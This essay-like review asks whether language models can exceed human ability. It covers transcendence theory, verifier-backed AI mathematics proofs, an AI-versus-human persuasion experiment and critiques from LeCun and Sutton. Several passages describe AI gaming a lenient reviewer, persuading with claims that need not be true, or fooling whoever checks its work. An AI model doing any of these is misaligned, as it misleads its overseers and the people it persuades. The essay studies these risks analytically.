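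Practice is the explanation that best fits the table, and verifiers matter largely because they let models practice more. When a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of problems, whereas each attempt at a research project takes days. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues allowed per attempt, a single training update that used eight attempts at one question could cost up to $24,000, and experts would have to review all eight papers.

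AI reviewers could reduce that cost if their judgments were accurate, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest this might allow rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But their experiment also shows how this could go wrong, because one of the outside reviewing tools was much more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A model trained on such a reviewer's judgments would learn to write papers that the reviewer rates highly.

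## Whether a model trained on human text can exceed the people who wrote it

To surpass people at research, a system has to produce results that nobody has written down. Pretraining seems to prepare a model poorly for this, because it rewards the model for writing what people would write. According to the ceiling argument, an imitator can be no better than its sources, so a language model might match people but could never surpass them.

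Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, under certain conditions, a model that gives answers as often as they appear in its training text can't outperform the best person who wrote that text. Suppose three chemists answer questions correctly 50%, 60% and 70% of the time. Each writes a third of the training text on every question, and a model learns exactly how often each answer occurs. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it will be right 60% of the time, the average of the three. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best chemist.

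The proof applies only if the system samples answers in the proportions it learned. It doesn't apply if, for example, the system always picks the most common answer or discards answers that fail a check.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

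10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time, although no single source does better than 60%. With 25 such sources, the majority would be right about 85% of the time.

Shared errors remove this advantage. If all five sources copied their answers from the same book, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. A majority can even do worse than its members. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time on half the questions but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a misconception is common. Each source still averages 60%. The majority gets 99% of the easier questions right but only 16% of the others, or 58% overall.

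A language model can take this kind of vote without counting answers, because its probabilities already reflect how often writers gave each one. A setting called temperature controls how the model samples. At 1, it samples in proportion to its probabilities, and near 0 it almost always picks the most probable answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move from a written record of the game so far, without showing them a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300, and another from those up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

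The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500 when the temperature was near 0. By the usual rating formula, even a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and if they blunder in different ways, the most popular move avoids most of the blunders.

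The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training data varied less. They suggested that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. Voting can remove players' random mistakes, but it can't produce a plan that none of them would think of. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

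### Combining what different people know

A model can also outperform the people it learns from when they know different things. Suppose five specialists know everything about their own fields, and guess at random among ten possible answers to questions about the other four. On an exam that covers all five fields equally, each specialist scores 28% on average. When their answers to any question are pooled, the right answer gets 28% of the total on average and each wrong answer gets 8%. A model that learns these proportions and picks the most common answer therefore gets every question right.

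Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this, but real people don't guess at random outside their fields. If the other four specialists share a misconception about the law, they outvote the lawyer four to one. This is less of a problem if lawyers write most of the text about law, or if the model learns whose answers to rely on.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call these two effects skill denoising and skill selection. They add a third, skill generalisation, in which a model goes beyond what any of its sources could do. They studied all three using simulated experts with different knowledge, and identified kinds of diversity in the training data that help a model surpass its sources. Experiments with simulated experts can show that these effects are possible, but not how much of a commercial model's ability comes from them.

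A model can also seem to make discoveries because it knows more of the literature than any one person does. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed. Finding this work was useful, and in a sense GPT-5 outdid an expert, but the solutions were not new.

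### Searching with a verifier

A system that can check its answers can solve a problem even if most of its attempts fail. Suppose each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being correct. In 3,000 independent attempts, the system has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a perfect verifier will identify. The verifier checks only whether the proof is logically valid, so it can accept one that nobody has written before.

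The verifier has to be very accurate, though. If it accepted 1% of wrong attempts, then out of 3,000 attempts it would accept about 30 wrong proofs and about three correct ones.

Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, gives mathematicians an unusually good verifier. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters.

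### Problems that nobody had solved

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the best-documented test. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered important and difficult, all open as of August 2026. Five models got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

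Epoch AI also gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the 68 problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, but proved two others in only one attempt out of three.

Two out of 68 is a low score, but even one success refutes the strict ceiling argument, because there was no solution for the model to imitate. The score understates how often Astra can find a proof, since writing it in Lean may be a large project. An earlier AI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

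That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed result related to, but weaker than, the Riemann hypothesis. A panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

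The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, citing an OpenAI representative, that the company published about half the results without full verification. The sign error is an example of a plausible falsehood in a long, expert-looking text. Lean would have rejected the step, so the unformalised results deserve much less confidence than the formalised ones.

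OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These fall into 372 groups, but a group may contain several results, so dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that one agent produced nearly all of them in response to a single prompt. This suggests the model needed little human guidance, but outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't published the prompts.

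A month earlier, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had presented a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested the model may have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. Lean can confirm a proof but can't show where its ideas came from, which is what matters for the ceiling argument.

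### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the number of primes up to a given size stays very close to a known estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean.

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. They made four checks:

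- The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is identical to that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the axioms of set theory. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

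The proof's correctness is therefore much more certain than Claude's share of the credit. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, he says, Claude "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps. He isn't yet an expert on the parts that Claude worked out. The result shows that a mathematician and a model together can do what no mathematician had done alone, but Claude might not have succeeded if someone had just given it the problem.

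*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) predicts that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics. That seems right for some of the work of proving theorems, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the argument would fill about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. One team has already reduced the proof's 17 million lines to about 76,000, according to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026). The proof's length may therefore be a poor measure of how hard its ideas are to understand.

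### Persuasion

A proof checker catches errors in mathematics, but persuasion has no such check, and people can persuade others without telling the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed opinions, compared with a non-political chat, and how much more AI changed them.

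| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. Even so, no debater's estimated effect was as large as the AI systems' average.

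The AI systems surpassed the debaters by making more claims in the same conversation. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, they found no difference in persuasiveness between it and debaters who had spent another eight hours practising against AI and studying its replies. At human speed, then, AI was about as persuasive as the best people, which roughly fits the ceiling argument.

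Those claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up. A plausibility engine could therefore surpass people at persuasion without tracking the truth, which the plausibility argument allows for in some domains.

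AI also did better than people when money was at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Among the people researchers contacted again after five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to a doctor talking to a patient or a politician speaking to a crowd.

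### Beliefs that run ahead of the data

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg make a different case for a ceiling in "Theory Is All You Need" (2024). They argue that a language model predicts from past data, so it favours whatever those data support. But new knowledge often begins with a belief that the available data do not support. Someone who holds such a belief can work out what would have to be true for it to be right, run experiments and produce new data.

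Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. Before 1903, many failed attempts and the opinions of eminent scientists suggested that it was impractical. The Wright brothers believed otherwise, and they divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and worked on each. A model trained on everything people had written by 1900 would probably have reproduced the sceptics' view.

The mathematical results count against the broadest version of this argument. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that one of the company's models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026. Mathematicians usually expect their conjectures to be true, so the model reached a conclusion that contradicted at least part of the written record.

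Search can sometimes serve the purpose that Felin and Holweg assign to belief. A system that can make thousands of attempts doesn't need to believe in any of them if it can recognise the one that works. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching far more moves than a person could. He reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador is not a mathematician and analysed the proof automatically, so his comparison is only suggestive.

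People still supplied some of the direction. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, Erdős had posed or studied the problems in Epoch AI's test, and OpenAI chose its 4,000 problems. Trying an idea in mathematics also costs little, so a model can try many. If each attempt means building an aircraft or running a clinical trial, nobody can afford to try thousands of ideas, so someone has to commit to one before the evidence supports it. The agents that attempted open-ended research were bad at committing to ideas, since they dropped them as soon as a test failed.

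Felin and Holweg's argument is therefore more convincing for expensive experiments than for mathematics. But belief can't fully explain discovery even when experiments are expensive, because inventors of perpetual-motion machines also held beliefs that went beyond the data. The Wright brothers used gliders and a wind tunnel to find out which of their ideas were wrong.

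## Whether general intelligence needs truth-tracking, or something else that language models lack

Premise 4 of the plausibility argument is that human-level performance in every domain requires truth-tracking. The simplest case for it is that people who act on false beliefs usually fail. An aircraft designed around a wrong figure for lift, for example, won't fly, however convincing the figure looked. A system that gets as much done as people do therefore needs some way to make its actions depend on the facts.

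Long inquiries provide another reason, because they start with mistakes that somebody has to find. Reynolds gives the example of fever, which doctors once judged by whether a patient felt hot. Thermometers, calibration standards and records then exposed errors in one another that a good definition of "fever" could not have revealed on its own, and researchers eventually revised their estimates of normal body temperature.

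### A theorem about competent agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned the point about action into a theorem. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of these probabilities. They assume that the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most *n* sub-goals in sequence, and that it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can watch the agent's choices can then work out each probability *P* with an error of at most

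√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a sticky warehouse door opens on 70% of pushes. A robot can press a red button to bet that the door will open at most *k* times in 100 pushes, or a blue button to bet that it will open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses blue when *k* is 50 and red when *k* is 90. It switches at about 70, so an observer who varies *k* can learn how often the door opens just by watching which button the robot presses.

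If an agent handles goals with 101 parts and succeeds at least 90% as often as possible, the formula limits its error to 7.5 percentage points on an event with a probability of 50%. With 1,001 parts, the limit falls to 2.4 points. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible on goals that long must still estimate the probability to within 7.1 points. But for a rare event, such as one that happens once in 1,000 times, the first agent's error could be nearly five times the true probability, so it may know almost nothing about that event.

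Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model of the environment from each agent's choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole environment.

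The theorem supports premise 4 if truth-tracking means sensitivity. If the door opened on only 30% of pushes, a competent robot would switch buttons at about 30. The theorem gives less support if truth-tracking means corrective control, because it assumes that the probabilities never change. A robot that learned about the door in the factory could meet the theorem's conditions and still not notice if someone later oiled the hinges and the door began to open more often.

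The theorem also creates a problem for defenders of the plausibility argument, because it applies however the agent was designed or trained. If a language-model agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps in some environment, it must contain a predictive model of that environment, even if it started by predicting text. Success at software tasks doesn't prove that the agent has a model of the whole world. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that any policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one.

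Richens and colleagues also prove that agents whose goals end after one step don't need such a model. This bears on a claim by Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of Scaled Cognition, in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He calls current systems "plausibility engines" and says that optimising them for anything except truth will erode the truth. He lists user satisfaction and task completion among the goals that developers pursue instead. The simulated shop supports his claim about user satisfaction. His claim is less convincing for task completion, because a system can't reliably complete long tasks while being wrong about what its actions do, unless it can fool whoever checks the result.

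### How much truth people need

People manage with many false beliefs. A good electrician may think that goldfish forget everything in seconds, and a good surgeon may be a bad investor. If human-level intelligence means the intelligence of one ordinary person, a system could have it and still be unreliable about most subjects outside one line of work. This objection to requiring truth-tracking is weaker when the standard is human performance in every domain, because a system then has to match the electrician at wiring and a competent investor at investing.

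Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, warn against the "performance-existence fallacy" of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who decide that humans can't have minds because we don't remember what happened 742 days ago. The warning is sound, but premise 4 is about performance, so someone can accept both. The example is more useful as a reminder that human-level intelligence includes human faults, so a system can reach it without being more reliable than the people it is compared with.

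Some tasks also reward plausibility. The persuasion experiments showed that AI can beat elite debaters with claims that need not be true, and a poison in a novel only has to convince the reader. In other fields, people can't check much either. Reynolds notes that in frontier science and remote history, the effects of errors may be delayed or diffuse, and there are fewer ways to correct them. A historian of a city that left only three inscriptions has little to check a theory against, so a language model with the same inscriptions may not be at much disadvantage.

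Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that every domain requires truth-tracking. The argument can use a much weaker version, which is that in at least one domain, matching competent people requires correcting errors against facts that emerge during the work. This is almost certainly true, because a nurse, for example, has to notice when a patient is reacting badly to a drug and can't learn that from text written before the patient fell ill.

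This version is easy to defend because it leaves most of what the argument must prove to premise 3. For that premise, the defender has to show that a language-model system can't get the necessary correction in that *same* domain. The fact that language models invent citations doesn't help show this about nursing, where the system could read a heart monitor. The best candidates are domains where adding a tool doesn't seem to be enough, such as physical work or jobs that people take months to learn. Several well-known critics offer reasons why language models would fail in these domains, but most of those reasons don't mention truth.

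### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun thinks language models don't understand how actions change the world. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. An AI with a world model can plan by imagining several actions and choosing the one with the best predicted result. He called the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence "complete BS" and said almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

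LeCun's alternative is to learn mainly from video and other sensory data. The method language models use to predict text is hard to apply to video, because a model can score every word in a dictionary but not every possible picture. If a glass at the edge of a table may fall to the left or the right, a network trained to get each pixel right on average will predict a blur of both. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) turns each scene into an abstract description, then predicts the next description, which might amount to "the glass is on the floor, in pieces". According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun says his company's video models can already spot physically impossible events.

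LeCun supports this by comparing the data a language model reads with the data a small child sees. His *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) gives an early version of the comparison, and Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports the lower estimate for vision that LeCun uses now.

| | 2024 version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
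| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 terabytes |
| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Data from both eyes | 20 megabytes a second | 2 megabytes a second |
| Total visual data | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Child's lead | About 58 times | About 2 times |

LeCun first estimated that a child takes in about 58 times as much data as a language model (he rounded it to 50). His later estimate is about twice as much, mostly because he now assumes that each nerve fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten. Even the later estimate supports his main point, that a model can be trained on more text than anyone could read without having seen more of everything. A person would need about 400,000 years to read the model's training text, but one pair of eyes takes in as much raw data in four years, and much of what that data contains about how objects move may never have been written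 down.

However, bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. By this calculation, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as the text of about 12,000 novels. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces LeCun's answer, that video is redundant but this kind of learning needs redundancy. LeCun is right that a network can learn to predict one part of a scene from another only if the parts are related. But a blank wall is as redundant as a scene can be and teaches almost nothing, so the number of bytes still doesn't measure how much a child learns.

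The comparison also leaves out what evolution built into the child's brain, and the fact that children act on the world as well as watching it. Children born blind miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around. This shows that the visual data isn't essential, but not that text is enough, since blind children still have touch and hearing.

The contrast is more striking for language. *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately high estimate that a child could hear at most about 105 million words in four years. A model that trains on 20 trillion tokens gets more than 100,000 times as much. LeCun could say that children need fewer words because they can see what the words refer to. But the brain may just learn more from each example. If so, training today's networks on video wouldn't close the gap.

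LeCun's predictions have a mixed record. He wrote in his 2024 slides that autoregressive language models were not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics, or using tools such as calculators and search engines. Systems built on these models now do all of these things, and do some of them very well. The program that GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict a maze game even comes close to what LeCun means by a world model.

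He can reply that a game board is much simpler than a kitchen. He notes in his slides that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and that a 10-year-old can clear a dinner table on the first try. By contrast, Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Waymo's self-driving system has travelled more than 200 million miles and still makes strange mistakes. But Waymo's system learns from real and simulated driving, unlike a chatbot trained on text, so its slow progress suggests a weakness in current AI generally, not one specific to language models.

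Experiments with robots could settle much of this. LeCun's diagnosis would be wrong if a robot that got most of its knowledge from text could cook and clean in unfamiliar homes about as well as a person, without the kind of separately trained world model he proposes. His approach has some early results. Transformer describes a robot that used Meta's V-JEPA 2 to move unfamiliar objects on command.

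### Learning from consequences

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that an agent should learn from what happens when it acts. In the 1980s he and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, an algorithm that, according to Transformer, also drives the brain's dopamine system. It adjusts each prediction towards the next one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate),

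where α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, makes a move, and then thinks it has an 80% chance. With no reward yet and α at 0.1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 62%. At the end of the game, the actual result corrects the last estimate, and over many games the correction spreads back to earlier positions.

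Pretraining also corrects predictions, but it compares them with what a writer wrote next, while Sutton's algorithm compares them with what happened next. His objection is therefore closer to the plausibility argument than the other rival accounts are.

R&D World reports that Sutton publicly praised Gary Marcus for his criticism of language models, and that Marcus presents this as Sutton changing his mind. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that general methods that use a lot of computation beat methods based on human knowledge. That argument is compatible with criticising language models if training text counts as a form of human knowledge. Marcus's own view is harder to reconcile with the essay, because he wants to combine neural networks with specialised, designed components, and the essay is the best-known argument against doing that.

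Since this disagreement started, developers have also begun training language models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Training on text first helps because a learner that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, and a model that has read about a problem will sometimes solve it. On this view, the model starts with text and then learns from experience. Sutton's defenders can answer that this works only where a developer has prepared problems and ways to check the answers, whereas a person learns from whatever happens.

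Researchers could test whether starting from text helps an agent learn or limits how far it can improve. They could take two agents, one that started as a language model and one that started from scratch, and give both the same amount of experience in an unfamiliar line of work. If the first agent kept its lead and was still improving at the end, that would be strong evidence against the view that language models are the wrong place to start.

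### Learning that lasts

A model's weights are normally frozen once people start to use it, so an assistant can repeat a mistake it made days earlier. Many researchers therefore think the missing ability is continual learning, which means acquiring new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones.

This partly restates the plausibility argument. A model that keeps naming a prime minister who has left office lacks both continual learning and lasting uptake, which is one of the five features of Reynolds's corrective control. But continual learning also includes learning skills, and a new colleague who gets faster at a procedure every week isn't necessarily correcting false beliefs.

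Developers can partly get around frozen weights by giving the system a long prompt and a place to keep notes. If a system can take in a million tokens at once, or about 750,000 words, an employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day would reach that limit in less than eight working weeks. After that, the system has to summarise or search its notes, and it may leave out a detail that later matters. Notes also work better for facts than for skills. People don't learn the violin from written instructions alone, and the models that kept notebooks on a complex board game never got better at it.

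A developer could instead retrain the model regularly on what it has done, as developers already do when they release new versions. But training on new material can damage old abilities, and a system that learns from its users can also learn their mistakes. Neither problem is obviously unsolvable.

This account's prediction about work could be tested by comparing a language-model system that has spent six months in an office with a fresh copy that has only the office manual. If the experienced system outperformed the fresh copy by as much as an experienced employee outperforms a new one, the lack of continual learning would no longer be a reason to doubt that such systems can reach human level.

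### Whether a mind needs a body

Some critics say intelligence requires a body. This may mean only that physical jobs require one, which is true but gives no reason to think a language model couldn't control a body. The stronger claim is that people build even abstract concepts from bodily experience, so a system without a body can't fully understand them.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, including the link between words and sensory experience, and concludes that no single improvement in design can satisfy them all. Bakshi is a lawyer working alone, and his list is speculative. He acknowledges that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to distinguish what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. Humans have bodies, childhoods and a need for sleep, for example, and general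 intelligence probably doesn't require all three. This problem affects the whole debate about embodiment.

LeCun's view doesn't require a humanlike body. His world models learn a good deal by observation. According to The Next Web, he said at the RAISE Summit in Paris that the near-term uses of world models are industrial, such as controlling factories and engines. A system that controls an engine needs sensors and a model of what its actions do, but not hands.

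Defenders of language models can say that text contains much of what people learned with their bodies, just as someone who has never been to sea can learn a lot about sailing from books. The strong claim that general intelligence requires a body or sensory experience would be much harder to defend if a system with no body and no sensory training could diagnose unfamiliar mechanical faults from written descriptions as well as an experienced mechanic given the same descriptions. If the system did well only on faults that people often write about, that would give the critics some support.

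### What experts expect

The most quoted survey on the subject is in a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of 475 respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The answer depends on what counts as a current approach. Someone who expected language models to succeed with better memory and a new kind of training could have said "very unlikely", and some respondents may not have counted RLVR, which had only just become widespread. Respondents also weren't asked what was missing, so the 76% may include people who agree with LeCun, Sutton, Marcus or none of them.

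The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AGI would arrive instead of how. The panel answered in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition based on the 90th-percentile professional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have forecast accurately on many subjects. Combining the experts' two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These forecasts cover AI of any kind, so they don't conflict with the AAAI survey.

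The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the median forecast, but it doesn't establish how much earlier. Experts could greatly underestimate AI's test scores and still be roughly right about how long it will take AI to do whole jobs.

People who build the systems expect AGI sooner. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that AGI was possible within five years. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. But LeCun said in his Brown lecture that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they were on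 a good path. He does expect machines to surpass people in all domains eventually, as he said on his 2024 slides.

Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, takes a middle position. He said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His point about experience closely resembles Sutton's.

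Nearly all of these people have money or careers at stake. Google and OpenAI sell language-model systems and need investors to believe in them. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop his alternative. Smith (2025), in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*, reported that he was seeking $3.5 billion before the company had launched. Klein's company competes for customers who worry about unreliable AI. Given these incentives, Vinyals's admission of what his own models lack deserves extra weight, as does Transformer's observation, in an article about the sceptics' companies, that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.
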